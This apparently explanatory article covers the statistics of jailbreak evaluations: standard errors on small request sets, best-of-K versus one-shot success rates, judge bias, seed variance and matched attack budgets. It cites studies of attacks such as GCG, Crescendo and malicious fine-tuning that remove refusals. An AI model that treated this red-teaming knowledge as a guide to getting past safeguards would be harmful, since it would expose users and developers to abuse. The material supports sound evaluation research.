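# Seed variance and statistical power in comparisons of attacks and defenses for language models

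## How attacks and defenses are compared, and why chance matters

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a phishing campaign or a weapon. A jailbreak attack is an input, or a procedure for producing inputs, that gets a model to comply anyway. A safety defense is any measure that makes this harder. Papers on attacks and defenses usually rank methods by attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a response that a judge labels harmful. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule or another model.

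Many of these rates come from one run over a few hundred requests or fewer, and a second run would give a somewhat different number. Seed variance is the spread of results between runs that differ only in their random choices. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Both matter when judging whether a method that scores a few points better than another is better or scored that way by chance.

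*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) divides defenses into system-level and model-level. A system-level defense adds something around an unchanged model, such as a filter on inputs or outputs. A model-level defense changes the model itself, often by further training. The division matters for statistics because training adds its own randomness.

### The usual procedure

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a jailbreak evaluation that starts from a set of forbidden requests. The attack transforms each request, the target model (the model under attack) answers the transformed version, and a judge scores the answer. The researchers then divide the number of successes by the number of requests and enter one percentage per method in a table. To compare defenses, they keep the attack the same and change the model or its protection. The defense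 with the lower percentage is considered better.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared eight attacks using three openly available models and 50 requests. They used three judges: a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and a language model following written scoring instructions. With 50 requests, each success adds two percentage points to an attack's success rate. Against Llama 2, as scored by the language-model judge, an attack based on fictional scenarios succeeded on 15 requests (30%), one based on persuasion on 11 (22%), and one based on automated search on 9 (18%). Nguyen and colleagues state that they do not claim their differences are statistically significant, a caution many papers omit.

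The public sets of requests are small. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) collects 100 harmful behaviors under the name JBB-Behaviors, along with 100 harmless ones on the same topics to check that a defense does not simply refuse everything. StrongREJECT (Souly and colleagues) has 313 requests. HarmBench has 510, of which 400 are text-only and 110 involve an image. AdvBench, an older set, has 520 by the usual count, although the paper that introduced it, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), describes 500.

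Papers often use only part of a request set. In *Position* (2026), which argues that safety evaluations lack robustness, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues point to evaluations on 40, 50, 100 and 159 requests. They report that papers often document poorly, or not at all, how the requests were selected. One reason for using fewer requests is the compute required. By their count, one widely used search attack needs 256,000 passes through the target model for each request.

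The number of requests in a set can also overstate how much information it provides. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions. Near-copies of a request tend to succeed or fail together, so these 24 provide less information than 24 unrelated requests would. The sets also overlap, with 18% of JBB-Behaviors and about 10% of StrongREJECT coming from AdvBench, so tests on two of these sets are not fully independent.

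### Estimate, estimand and seed

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, imagine a team whose new attack succeeds 65% of the time, compared with 40% for an existing one. The new attack did better in that experiment, but calling it the better attack is a claim about requests that nobody has tried, much as doctors use a drug trial to draw conclusions about patients who were not in it. Statisticians call the measured rate an estimate and the underlying quantity it estimates the estimand.

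The uncertainty in a comparison depends on what is being estimated. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed list of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they include the uncertainty from which questions happened to be on the list. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Calling one attack stronger than another is normally a claim about the wider population of requests, since few readers care about the particular requests tested.

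Software is another source of chance. Programs make random choices with a random number generator, and the seed is the number that starts the generator and so determines a run's choices. With a different seed, the target model may word its answer differently, an attack may try other candidates, and a judge that is a language model may give a different verdict. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) write in *The Great Pretender* that most papers run a single seed and report the resulting rate as if it were deterministic. Fixing the seed makes a result easier to repeat, but that result can still be unusually high or low.

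### The standard error

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and its estimand due to chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives it for language-model evaluations by treating the *n* questions as random draws from a very large unseen population. In a jailbreak evaluation each request scores 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the success rate in the population is *p*, one score has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and the average of *n* independent scores has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The standard error is the square root of that:

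SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

Since nobody knows *p*, the observed rate takes its place. For the difference between two rates measured separately, the variances add:

SE of the difference = √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

Applied to the sizes above, with success rates near 50%, the formulas give these values in percentage points:

| Requests | Where the number occurs | SE of one rate | SE of a difference |
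|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | smallest subset that Beyer and colleagues cite | 7.9 | 11.2 |
| 50 | Nguyen and colleagues | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| 100 | JBB-Behaviors | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| 159 | largest subset that Beyer and colleagues cite | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 313 | StrongREJECT | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 400 | HarmBench, text only | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 520 | AdvBench | 2.2 | 3.1 |

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of requests, so halving it takes four times as many requests. It is largest when the success rate is 50% and smaller towards 0% or 100%. At a success rate of 10%, 100 requests give a standard error of 3 percentage points.

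A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For 75 successes in 150 requests, this formula gives 42.0% to 58.0%. Beyer and colleagues use an exact method for counts and get 41.7% to 58.3%, and they expect the real uncertainty to be higher. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that if researchers computed such intervals repeatedly in valid applications, 95% of them on average would contain the true value. This does not mean that a particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it.

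A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real difference and the calculation's other assumptions held. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less.

### Sixty against fifty

Suppose one attack succeeds on 60 of 100 requests and another on 50 of 100. The standard errors are √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 points, and √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5.0 points. The standard error of the difference is √(4.9² + 5.0²), which is 7.0 points. The gap of 10 points is then 1.4 standard errors. Its 95% interval runs from about −4 to +24 points, and the p-value is about 0.15. Two equally strong attacks would produce a gap of 10 points or more, in one direction or the other, in roughly 15 of every 100 such comparisons. (A paired comparison, which works from the differences on each request, can give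 a smaller standard error when both attacks ran on the same requests.)

The data are therefore compatible with no difference, but also with a difference of 20 points, so it would also be a mistake to conclude that the attacks are equally strong. Greenland and colleagues stress that a p-value above 0.05 means only that "no difference" is one of many hypotheses that fit the data. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found persistent misreadings in every group, from students to researchers and teachers of methodology.

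In the ranking by Nguyen and colleagues, the fictional-scenario attack led the persuasion attack by 8 points on 50 requests. By the same arithmetic, the standard error of that difference is 8.7 points, so the order could easily change with another 50 requests. Large gaps are much less likely to reverse. The imagined gap between 65% and 40% would be 3.7 standard errors with 100 requests per attack and 2.3 with 40. Beyer and colleagues accept that small sets can show that a new approach works if its effect is large enough.

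### Where the noise comes from

Chance enters a comparison in five places:

- Prompt noise, which some papers call data noise, comes from having tested these requests and not others of the same kind.
- Response noise, or prediction noise, arises because a model that samples its words can refuse a request once and comply with the same request the next time.
- Training-run noise is the variation between models that one training recipe produces with different seeds or a different order of the data.
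- Attack-search noise is the variation between repeated runs of the procedure that looks for a working attack.
- Judge noise is a judge's random disagreement with itself about the same response.

The standard error formula captures only part of this variation. It accounts for whatever varies independently from one request to the next, namely the choice of request, the sampled response, and the judge's inconsistency on borderline answers. It leaves out anything that all the requests share. If a defense happened to come out of training unusually strong, or if a search found one unusually effective text that the attacker then adds to every request, all 100 scores would be affected together, and the 7 points in the example would be too small.

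Judge noise alone can be large in a small test. Monteuuis and colleagues give an example with ten responses, of which seven are clearly harmful and three are borderline. The judge's verdict on each borderline response is effectively a coin toss, so the measured rate of harmful responses can range from 70% to 100% even when the attack and the responses stay the same.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports how much attack results changed when the same evaluation was run twice. Each run tested attacks on 100 harmful behaviors, with 100 draws for each. On three target models, the number of behaviors the attack succeeded on barely changed, going from 67 to 69, from 22 to 23, and from 22 to 22. On a fourth, a defended version of Gemma, it fell from 15 to 8. If someone had added a useless defense between those two runs, it would have appeared to cut the success rate nearly in half. The paper recommends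 treating comparisons in that low range as order-of-magnitude only.

### Noise and bias

Noise raises a result in some runs and lowers it in others, so it averages out over more requests or more runs of the right kind. Repetition does not remove bias, which shifts results in the same direction every time. When Souly and colleagues compared automated judges with human raters on a scale from 0 to 1, a judge that only searched for refusal phrases scored responses 0.48 too high on average. Nguyen and colleagues met a similar problem with attacks that translate the request into a less common language. The attacks' success rate was 96.0% according to the refusal-phrase judge and 2.7% according to the language-model judge. Of 50 responses from one model that the team looked through, 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping. The standard error for 150 cases is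 far smaller than the 93-point gap between the judges, so noise cannot explain it.

Bias distorts a comparison most when it differs between the things being compared. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which attacks on two models have the same true success rate, 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But the judge misses more harmful responses on one model and raises more false alarms on the other, so the expected measured rates are 46% and 60%. With 100 requests per model, that gap is about 2 standard errors, just enough to count as significant. With 400 it is about 4, so a larger study would make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

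## One attempt, the average or the best of many: what the rate estimates

In the constructed example that ended the previous section, a judge's errors distorted two estimates of the same quantity. Published rates often estimate different quantities. "Attack success rate" can mean the share of requests on which a single try worked or the share on which at least one of several hundred tries worked, and papers sometimes report both in the same table.

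### Two conditions for a comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a claim that one attack is stronger than another as a claim about estimands. To define an estimand, a researcher must fix a threat model, which consists of a distribution of harmful requests, a criterion of success, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The researcher must also choose a rule for combining several attempts on one request into one verdict. Changing any of these changes the estimand.

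Their first condition for a meaningful comparison is therefore conceptual coherence, which requires that the difference between the two estimands bear on the claim. The second is measurement validity, which requires each measured rate to accurately reflect its estimand. They present the first condition as necessary and the two together as sufficient.

Running more seeds narrows the interval around each rate but does not correct a mismatch in what the two rates measure. Similarly, if a drug trial compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, enrolling more patients would make both figures more precise but would do little to show which treatment is better.

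A success rate can lack validity because of the requests themselves, since a high rate is weak evidence about safety when few of the answers would clearly violate policy. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 attacks on 160 forbidden questions in 16 categories. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten questions on political activities against OpenAI's usage policy and found that answering one would clearly violate it, seven were borderline, and two were not violations.

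A conclusion can still hold when two methods were scored under different rules. If attack X breaks 60% of requests with one attempt each, and attack Y breaks 40% of the same requests with 50 attempts each, X is still ahead, because extra attempts could only raise X's rate. The conclusion is unreliable when the method with the higher rate also had the easier rule.

### One-shot and best-of-K rates

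The one-shot rate is the success rate when each request gets one attempt and one response. The best-of-K rate is the share of requests for which at least one of K attempts succeeds.

Suppose that an attempt on a particular request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the other attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all K fail with probability (1 − *p*)^K. The probability of at least one success is therefore

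1 − (1 − *p*)^K

For *p* = 0.01 and K = 392, the value of K in a published experiment described below, the result is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98. A request that the model refuses 99 times in 100 therefore counts as broken about 98% of the time.

| Chance of success per attempt | K = 1 | K = 50 | K = 392 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 4.9% | 32% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 39% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

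For a whole set of requests, the best-of-K rate is the average of this expression over the requests, each with its own *p*. The one-shot rate alone does not determine it. For example, one model might always comply with 10 of 100 requests and never with the other 90, while a second has a 10% chance of complying with each request on any attempt. Both have a one-shot rate of 10%, but with 50 attempts per request, the best-of-K rate is 10% for the first model and 99.5% for the second.

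### The best of 392 against one

Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies how the model samples its words. On Llama 2 13B Chat they reported a success rate of 0.89, against 0.31 for GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an automated prompt search. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two rates were measured differently. For Generation Exploitation, Huang and colleagues had collected eight responses under each of 49 sampling configurations, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed only that one. For GCG, they had judged a single response to the final prompt of a 500-step search.

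The 0.89 is in effect a best-of-392 rate, while the 0.31 is a one-shot rate. On 100 requests, a gap of 58 points would be about ten standard errors, so chance doesn't explain it, but the difference in how many attempts count could. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would give GCG credit for any success among 392 of the prompts it built during optimization. Generation Exploitation might win that test too, but we can't tell from the published numbers.

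They also reran the original study with 49 responses per request under every configuration. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 in nearly all configurations, while the best-of-49 rate was much higher in some than in others. In those configurations, many requests became less likely to succeed on a given try, but more rose from a practically zero chance to slightly above it, which is enough with 49 tries. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from counting the best of 49 responses. On the smaller 7B model, the one-shot rate rose more clearly, so the choice of configuration had some effect of its own there.

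### Resampling as a baseline

Because repetition alone raises the success rate so much, an attack scored on many attempts should have to do better than plain repetition. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat the 160 questions from the comparison by Chu and colleagues without modifying them, drew 50 responses to each, and counted a question as broken if any response succeeded. The success rate was 0.83. Chu and colleagues had reported 0.88 for LAA, the best attack they tested on that model, and below 0.6 for most of the others.

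Chouldechova and colleagues judged responses with the trained classifier from the Generation Exploitation experiments, while Chu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label each response on three aspects. Chouldechova and colleagues expect the two judges to mostly agree, but they did not test this, and with 50 responses to misjudge, a slightly more lenient classifier would produce a higher success rate. The 5-point gap therefore doesn't measure how much LAA adds. Even if both studies had used the same judge, the gap would be only about 1.3 standard errors on 160 questions, by the formula for separate samples.

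Other experiments give the baseline mixed support. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that in attacks spread over several turns of conversation, repeated runs of one fixed strategy eventually did about as well as working through a pool of different strategies. But *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) found that on Llama 3.1 8B, plain resampling succeeded on 46% of requests with 50 responses each and 65% with 1,000, while a variant of GCG succeeded on 84% with 50. Some attacks do much better than repetition, which is a reason to report the baseline next to them.

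### Rankings that change with K

The same study by Beyer and colleagues tested GCG on two models with 100 requests. With one response per request, the attack succeeded on 25% for Gemma 3 1B and 32% for Llama 3.1 8B, so Gemma looked safer. With 50 responses the rates were 73% and 65%, which reversed the ranking. Each gap is a little over one standard error, so neither ranking is reliable. Both rates clearly rose by a large amount, however, so the one-response rate is a poor guide to repeated use.

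*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal between two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini. With one attempt, randomly varying the request did worse than using a model trained to write attack prompts, but by the fifteenth attempt it did better.

Testing large values of K takes a lot of compute, so researchers may run fewer attempts and extrapolate. The simplest method is to put each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − *p*)^K, but this fails for requests with a low success rate, which matter most. If the true *p* is 0.003, the chance of seeing no success in 100 attempts is 74%. The method then predicts a rate of zero for any K, although the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 95%. Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 requests, using 100 attempts per request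 to predict the best-of-1,000 rate, and its predictions were off by 12.04 percentage points on average.

Their own method missed by 1.66 points. It assumes that the success probabilities of the requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fits the curve to the counts of successes. If *R* is the rate after *n* attempts, the predicted rate after N attempts is

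1 − (1 − *R*)(*n*/N)^α

where α comes from the fit and describes how many requests have a success probability close to zero. With 60% of requests broken after 100 attempts and α = 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 84%. If α has a standard error of 0.05, the 95% interval for that prediction runs from 80% to 87%. This interval treats the 60% as exact. On 159 requests that figure has a standard error of its own of about 4 points, so for claims about new requests the interval is too narrow.

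Estimating the best-of-K success rate requires no curve when a study has made at least K attempts per request. Given *c* successes in *n* attempts, the chance that a random selection of K of them contains a success is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, K)/C(*n*, K), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Two successes in ten attempts give a best-of-5 estimate of 78%, whereas plugging the observed 20% success rate into 1 − (1 − 0.2)<sup>5</sup> gives 67%.

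### Should seeds be averaged?

In most of machine learning, researchers run several seeds and report the mean. In security, an attacker can also run several seeds and keep the best result.

The argument for using the worst run for the defender is that attackers discard their failures, so an average over ten attack runs includes nine results that a determined attacker would never use. The attacker also has the advantage of moving second. As Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Few Steps Further*, a developer who publishes a model's weights commits to one defense, and the attacker then decides how much effort to spend on it. They tested six defenses against malicious fine-tuning, which is further training meant to remove a model's refusals. In all 72 runs the defended model was more harmful at the end of the attack than at release, though one defense kept harmfulness low on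 one model, and some attacks also damaged the model's general ability. Earlier reruns of two such defenses, RepNoise and TAR, had already overturned the original conclusions. Extremes also matter at scale, because a response with a probability of one in a million will occur about ten times in ten million conversations.

One argument for reporting the average is that papers usually recommend a method, and whoever adopts it gets one draw from its distribution of outcomes, for which the mean is the natural forecast. The maximum also grows with the number of runs, so reporting it favors teams with larger computing budgets. Real attackers can't always identify their best run, because someone who needs the model's help may be unable to tell a correct answer from a confident wrong one. Repetition can also expose an attack, since a provider can more easily filter one that sends many very similar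 prompts, as Beyer and colleagues note in *Position*.

Much of the disagreement goes away once one asks who can redraw each random choice:

- An attacker can restart a search and resend a prompt, so for attack-search noise and response noise the best of K is the right estimand, with K set to what the attacker can afford.
- The seed of a defense's training belongs to the developer, and no attacker can redraw it after release. A paper that recommends the training recipe should average over these seeds, and a safety claim about one released model should concern that model.
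- The judge's randomness belongs to the researcher. It should be averaged out, since a lucky verdict gives a real attacker nothing.

### Winning on the mean and losing on the maximum

The two views can rank defenses differently. Suppose that a researcher runs the same attack search five times against each of two defenses. Against defense A the success rates are 9%, 10%, 11%, 12% and 48%. Against defense B they are 22%, 23%, 24%, 25% and 26%. Defense A has the lower mean, 18% against 24%, and the higher maximum, 48% against 26%. Averaging the maximum over every possible selection of runs shows where the order changes:

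| Runs the attacker can afford | Expected best rate against A | Expected best rate against B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 26.0% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 33.5% | 25.5% |
| 5 | 48.0% | 26.0% |

Defense A is better against an attacker who gets one run but slightly worse against an attacker who gets two. A maximum over three runs in one paper therefore cannot be compared with a maximum over ten in another.

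The maximum is also much less certain than the mean of the stable defense suggests, because everything in the last row for A depends on a single run. If one run in five is that successful on average, about a third of studies with five runs would include no such run, and A would appear to win on both measures. The usual standard error does not describe this risk. Resampling the five observed rates does not remove it, because a resample cannot contain a value that was never observed.

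Picking the best run also inflates its rate. If ten equally strong runs each have a 50% chance of success on each of 100 requests, the best of them will score about 58% on average by luck alone, and the best of 50 such runs about 61%. Choosing the run on one set of requests and measuring its rate on another avoids this bias.

"Best" also needs a definition. An attacker may have to choose one run for all requests, as in the table, or may be allowed to choose a different run for each. The second rule gives a rate at least as high as the first, and possibly much higher if the runs succeed on different requests. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the label "Top-1" is used for both rules.

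### Matched budgets

A best-of-K rate depends on both the method and the amount of effort, so two such rates are comparable only at the same effort. In practice, effort varies widely. According to the sampling study by Beyer and colleagues, researchers usually score GCG on one response per request, another search attack called PAIR on up to 90, and Best-of-N jailbreaking, which tries random variations of the request, on up to 10,000.

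Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when the budgets are equal. They ran five multi-turn attacks on 159 requests, first with each attack's own budget of up to 50 exchanges with the target model, and then with a common limit of ten exchanges and no restarts. They also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter rule under which three judges had to agree. The success rates against GPT-4o were:

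| Attack | Own budget, own judge | Common budget, own judge | Common budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 44.7% |
| XTeaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 19.5% |

The limit on effort alone cut ActorBreaker's success rate by more than half. Crescendo rose from fourth place to first once all attacks had the same budget and judge. Its 5-point rise under the tighter limit is probably chance, since it is about one standard error and less effort should not help an attack. Crescendo's final lead over XTeaming is 7.5 points, or 1.4 standard errors, and XTeaming did better on GPT-5. The order at the top is therefore uncertain, but Foot-in-the-Door's drop is far too large to be chance.

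The budget also affects how effective a defense seems. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports success rates for Best-of-N jailbreaking at budgets from 1,200 to 7,200 attempts per request. On an undefended Llama 2 7B, the rate rose from 91.4% to 98.0%. With one defense, labeled RT, it rose from 40.7% to 58.0%, so the reduction due to the defense shrank from 51 percentage points to 40. With another, labeled CAT, it rose only from 17.3% to 22.0%, and the reduction stayed at about 75 points. Testing at only one budget would not have shown this difference. Carlini and colleagues, whom Zloczower and colleagues cite, recommend plotting success against the number of attack steps and checking that doubling the steps does not raise it.

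Comparing attacks at equal effort also requires a common unit. According to the sampling study, one step of GCG takes about as much computation as sampling 92 responses, so two attacks with the same number of steps or queries may use very different amounts of computation. In *Position*, Beyer and colleagues advise researchers to fix either the budget or the success rate and compare attacks on the other.

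### Many attempts, many false positives

Each additional attempt also gives the judge another chance to call a harmless response harmful. If the judge does so with probability *f*, independently each time, then a request that the model never answers still counts as broken with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^K, which is the earlier formula with *f* in place of *p*. For a perfectly safe model, a judge with a false positive rate of 1% would produce a one-shot rate of 1%, a best-of-50 rate of 39% and a best-of-392 rate of 98%.

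Real errors are less independent than this, since a judge that labels one refusal correctly will probably label similar ones correctly too. Beyer and colleagues checked the effect in their sampling study by having two people grade 400 responses that the judge had labeled harmful. The label was right for 59% of the responses from single-response tests. It was right for 54% of those that were the only response labeled harmful among all the samples for their request, where a best-of-K rate depends on one verdict. After correction, the best-of-50 rate of GCG on Gemma 3 1B fell only from 73% to 70%, because most broken requests had several responses labeled harmful.

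That correction assumes that errors on the same request are independent. If the judge misclassifies one kind of answer and the model keeps giving that kind of answer, all the positives for a request can be false, and the true rate is lower. Checking for this by reading the responses takes modest effort, because a best-of-K success needs only one confirmed harmful response per request.

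## Noise from the choice of prompts and from sampled responses

Even with matched budgets and a perfect judge, an attack success rate depends on which requests the researchers tested and which responses the model happened to give. Testing more requests reduces the noise from both sources, while collecting more responses per request reduces only the noise from the responses.

### Splitting the variance

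Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two with the law of total variance, a standard result in probability. Let *A* be the score of one response, 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not. It depends on the request *x* and on the seed *ε* that fixes the sampling. Then

Var(*A*) = Var<sub>*x*</sub>( E<sub>*ε*</sub>[*A*] ) + E<sub>*x*</sub>( Var<sub>*ε*</sub>[*A*] )

Here E<sub>*ε*</sub>[*A*] is the chance of a harmful response to one particular request, or *p*ᵢ for request *i*. The first term on the right is the prompt variance, which measures how much these chances differ from request to request. The second is the response variance, which measures how much the responses to a single request vary, averaged over all requests. If *p̄* is the average of the *p*ᵢ, then

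- prompt variance = average of (*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)²
- response variance = average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)
- total variance = *p̄*(1 − *p̄*)

The ordinary standard error formula uses the total variance, so with one response per request it already covers noise from both the choice of prompts and the sampled responses. A request adds the most to the response variance when the model has a 50% chance of answering it, and adds nothing when the model always refuses or always answers.

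The previous section described one model that always complies with the same 10 of 100 requests and another that complies with every request 10% of the time. Both have a total variance of 0.09 and a standard error of 3 points on 100 requests. The variance is all prompt noise for the first model and all response noise for the second.

A deterministic model has no response noise, but its score is still uncertain because it depends on the choice of questions. In Wang's example, one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52. Both always give the same answers, so a rerun would reproduce the 2-point lead. But if each model can answer about half of all such questions, its score on a fresh set of 100 has a standard deviation of 5 points, and the lead could easily disappear. The success rate of an attack that always works on the same 50 of 100 requests is uncertain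 for the same reason.

Prompt noise doesn't matter when the evaluator cares only about the prompts on the list. Wang's examples are a driving test with published questions and a set of famous open problems. In safety work, a developer might want to know whether an update blocks 40 specific prompts that users reported. Only response noise matters in that case, and a deterministic model would have none.

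The choice of wording for each request also adds sampling noise. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that rewriting a request, even without adversarial intent, can change the chance of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. A benchmark with one wording per request tests only one of the many ways a user might phrase it.

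### What repeated runs reveal

Repeated runs on the same benchmark with new seeds differ only through response noise (and the judge's inconsistency). They cannot reveal prompt noise, because the requests never change. With *n* requests and K responses to each, the standard error of the average is

SE = √( (prompt variance + response variance / K) / *n* )

Suppose that an attack always works on 20% of requests, never works on 60%, and works half the time on the remaining 20%. The success rate is 30%, the prompt variance is 0.16 and the response variance is 0.05. In percentage points, this gives:

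| Design | Prompt noise | Response noise | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 requests, 1 response each | 4.0 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 requests, 5 responses each | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| 100 requests, unlimited responses | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 500 requests, 1 response each | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

A researcher who ran the same 100 requests several times would find a standard deviation between runs of about 2.2 points, less than half of the uncertainty about new requests. Wang criticizes the confidence intervals reported for Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, because they include only this noise between runs.

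The second and fourth designs both use 500 responses, but new requests reduce the standard error much more than repeats do. Repeats are useful when no more requests of the same kind exist. They also help more when two methods are tested on the same requests, because the paired comparison removes part of the prompt noise and, as Wang's measurements on capability tests suggest, response noise is often most of what remains.

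The spread of a few total scores is also an imprecise measure of response noise. Wang simulated five runs on 100 questions that the model answers correctly half the time. Estimating the noise from the five totals gave about 500 times the variance of an estimate that used the five responses to each question, because the second method treats each question as a separate small experiment. The second method works only if the random choices for one question are independent of those for the others, which is true of sampling seeds but not of training seeds.

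Comparing the average of some runs with the average of all of them can make a score look more precise than it is. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) describes a safety-scoring tool whose developers ran it ten times on each model and compared averages over fewer runs with the ten-run average. For the safer models, the typical gap fell from 8.3 points with one run, on a scale from 0 to 100, to 0.9 points with nine. The paper concludes that ten runs bring a score to within roughly one point. But the nine runs are part of the ten, so the gap would shrink however noisy the tool was. If the runs are independent, a gap of 8.3 points for one run implies that the ten-run average is itself typically off by almost 3 points.

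### How often the label changes

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often a model's reaction to the same request changes. The study used 876 harmful requests, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, without any jailbreak attack. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each request 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A language-model judge labeled each of the 70,080 responses as refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

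Temperature controls how a model chooses its next token, which is a word or part of a word. At temperature 1, the model samples tokens according to the probabilities it computes. Lower temperatures favor the most probable tokens, and at temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding.

Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 responses. These figures mix the effect of the seed with the effect of changing the temperature. The rates within one temperature, where only the seed changed, were lower:

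| Model | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1.0 | All 20 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Part of this comes from the judge, which sometimes gave different labels to identical texts. This caused at least 9 of the 81 changes for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0.

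The number of responses also affects the rate. A request with a 5% chance of an unusual label has a 23% chance of showing it in five responses and a 64% chance in twenty, so the last column would be higher than the others even if temperature had no effect. The rate also depends on the number of labels. It averaged 24.9% over the four models before Larsen reduced the labels to two, which is all an attack success rate is computed from. The average fell to 17.8% when partial compliance was merged with compliance and to 11.4% when it was merged with refusal.

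The changes were concentrated in certain kinds of requests. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Leaving out the copyright requests would therefore make the same models look considerably more consistent.

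Larsen recommends at least three responses per request, with a majority vote on the label. For Llama, a single response matched the majority of five in 90.3% of cases at temperature 1.0 and in 98.7% at temperature 0. Voting makes each request's label more repeatable, but it changes the quantity being estimated. A request with a 30% chance of a harmful response adds 0.30 to the expected number of successes under averaging, but only 0.16 under a majority vote of five. Averaging is therefore the right choice for estimating a one-shot rate.

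### Unstable requests, stable scores

If a fifth of all labels can change, the benchmark score usually moves by much less than 20 points, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose that 20 of 100 requests are coin flips and the other 80 always give the same result. The number of successes among the 20 has a variance of 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5, so the score has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2 points, even though ten labels differ on average between any two runs.

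Larsen's rates imply similar figures. With two possible labels, the chance that five responses to one request disagree is 1 − *p*⁵ − (1 − *p*)⁵, or 5*v* − 5*v*², where *v* = *p*(1 − *p*) is the request's response variance. Since *v* is at most 0.25, the average response variance is between 0.20 and 0.27 times the share of requests with changing labels. The highest rate within one temperature, 23.6%, gives a standard deviation of at most 2.5 points on 100 requests and 0.9 on all 876. Reducing the three labels to two could only lower these limits.

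Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, give a comparable result. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) reports four runs of attacks on coding agents. A single run succeeded in 46.0% of cases on average, and at least one run succeeded in 51.0% of cases with two runs, 53.4% with three and 55.0% with four. For a case with success probability *p*, a second run raises the chance of at least one success by 1 − (1 − *p*)² − *p* = *p*(1 − *p*), which is the response variance. Its average over the cases is 0.05, about a fifth of the total variance of 0.46 × 0.54 = 0.25. The other four-fifths comes from differences between cases, including differences between the models pooled in these figures. Response noise on 100 such cases would again be about 2.2 points.

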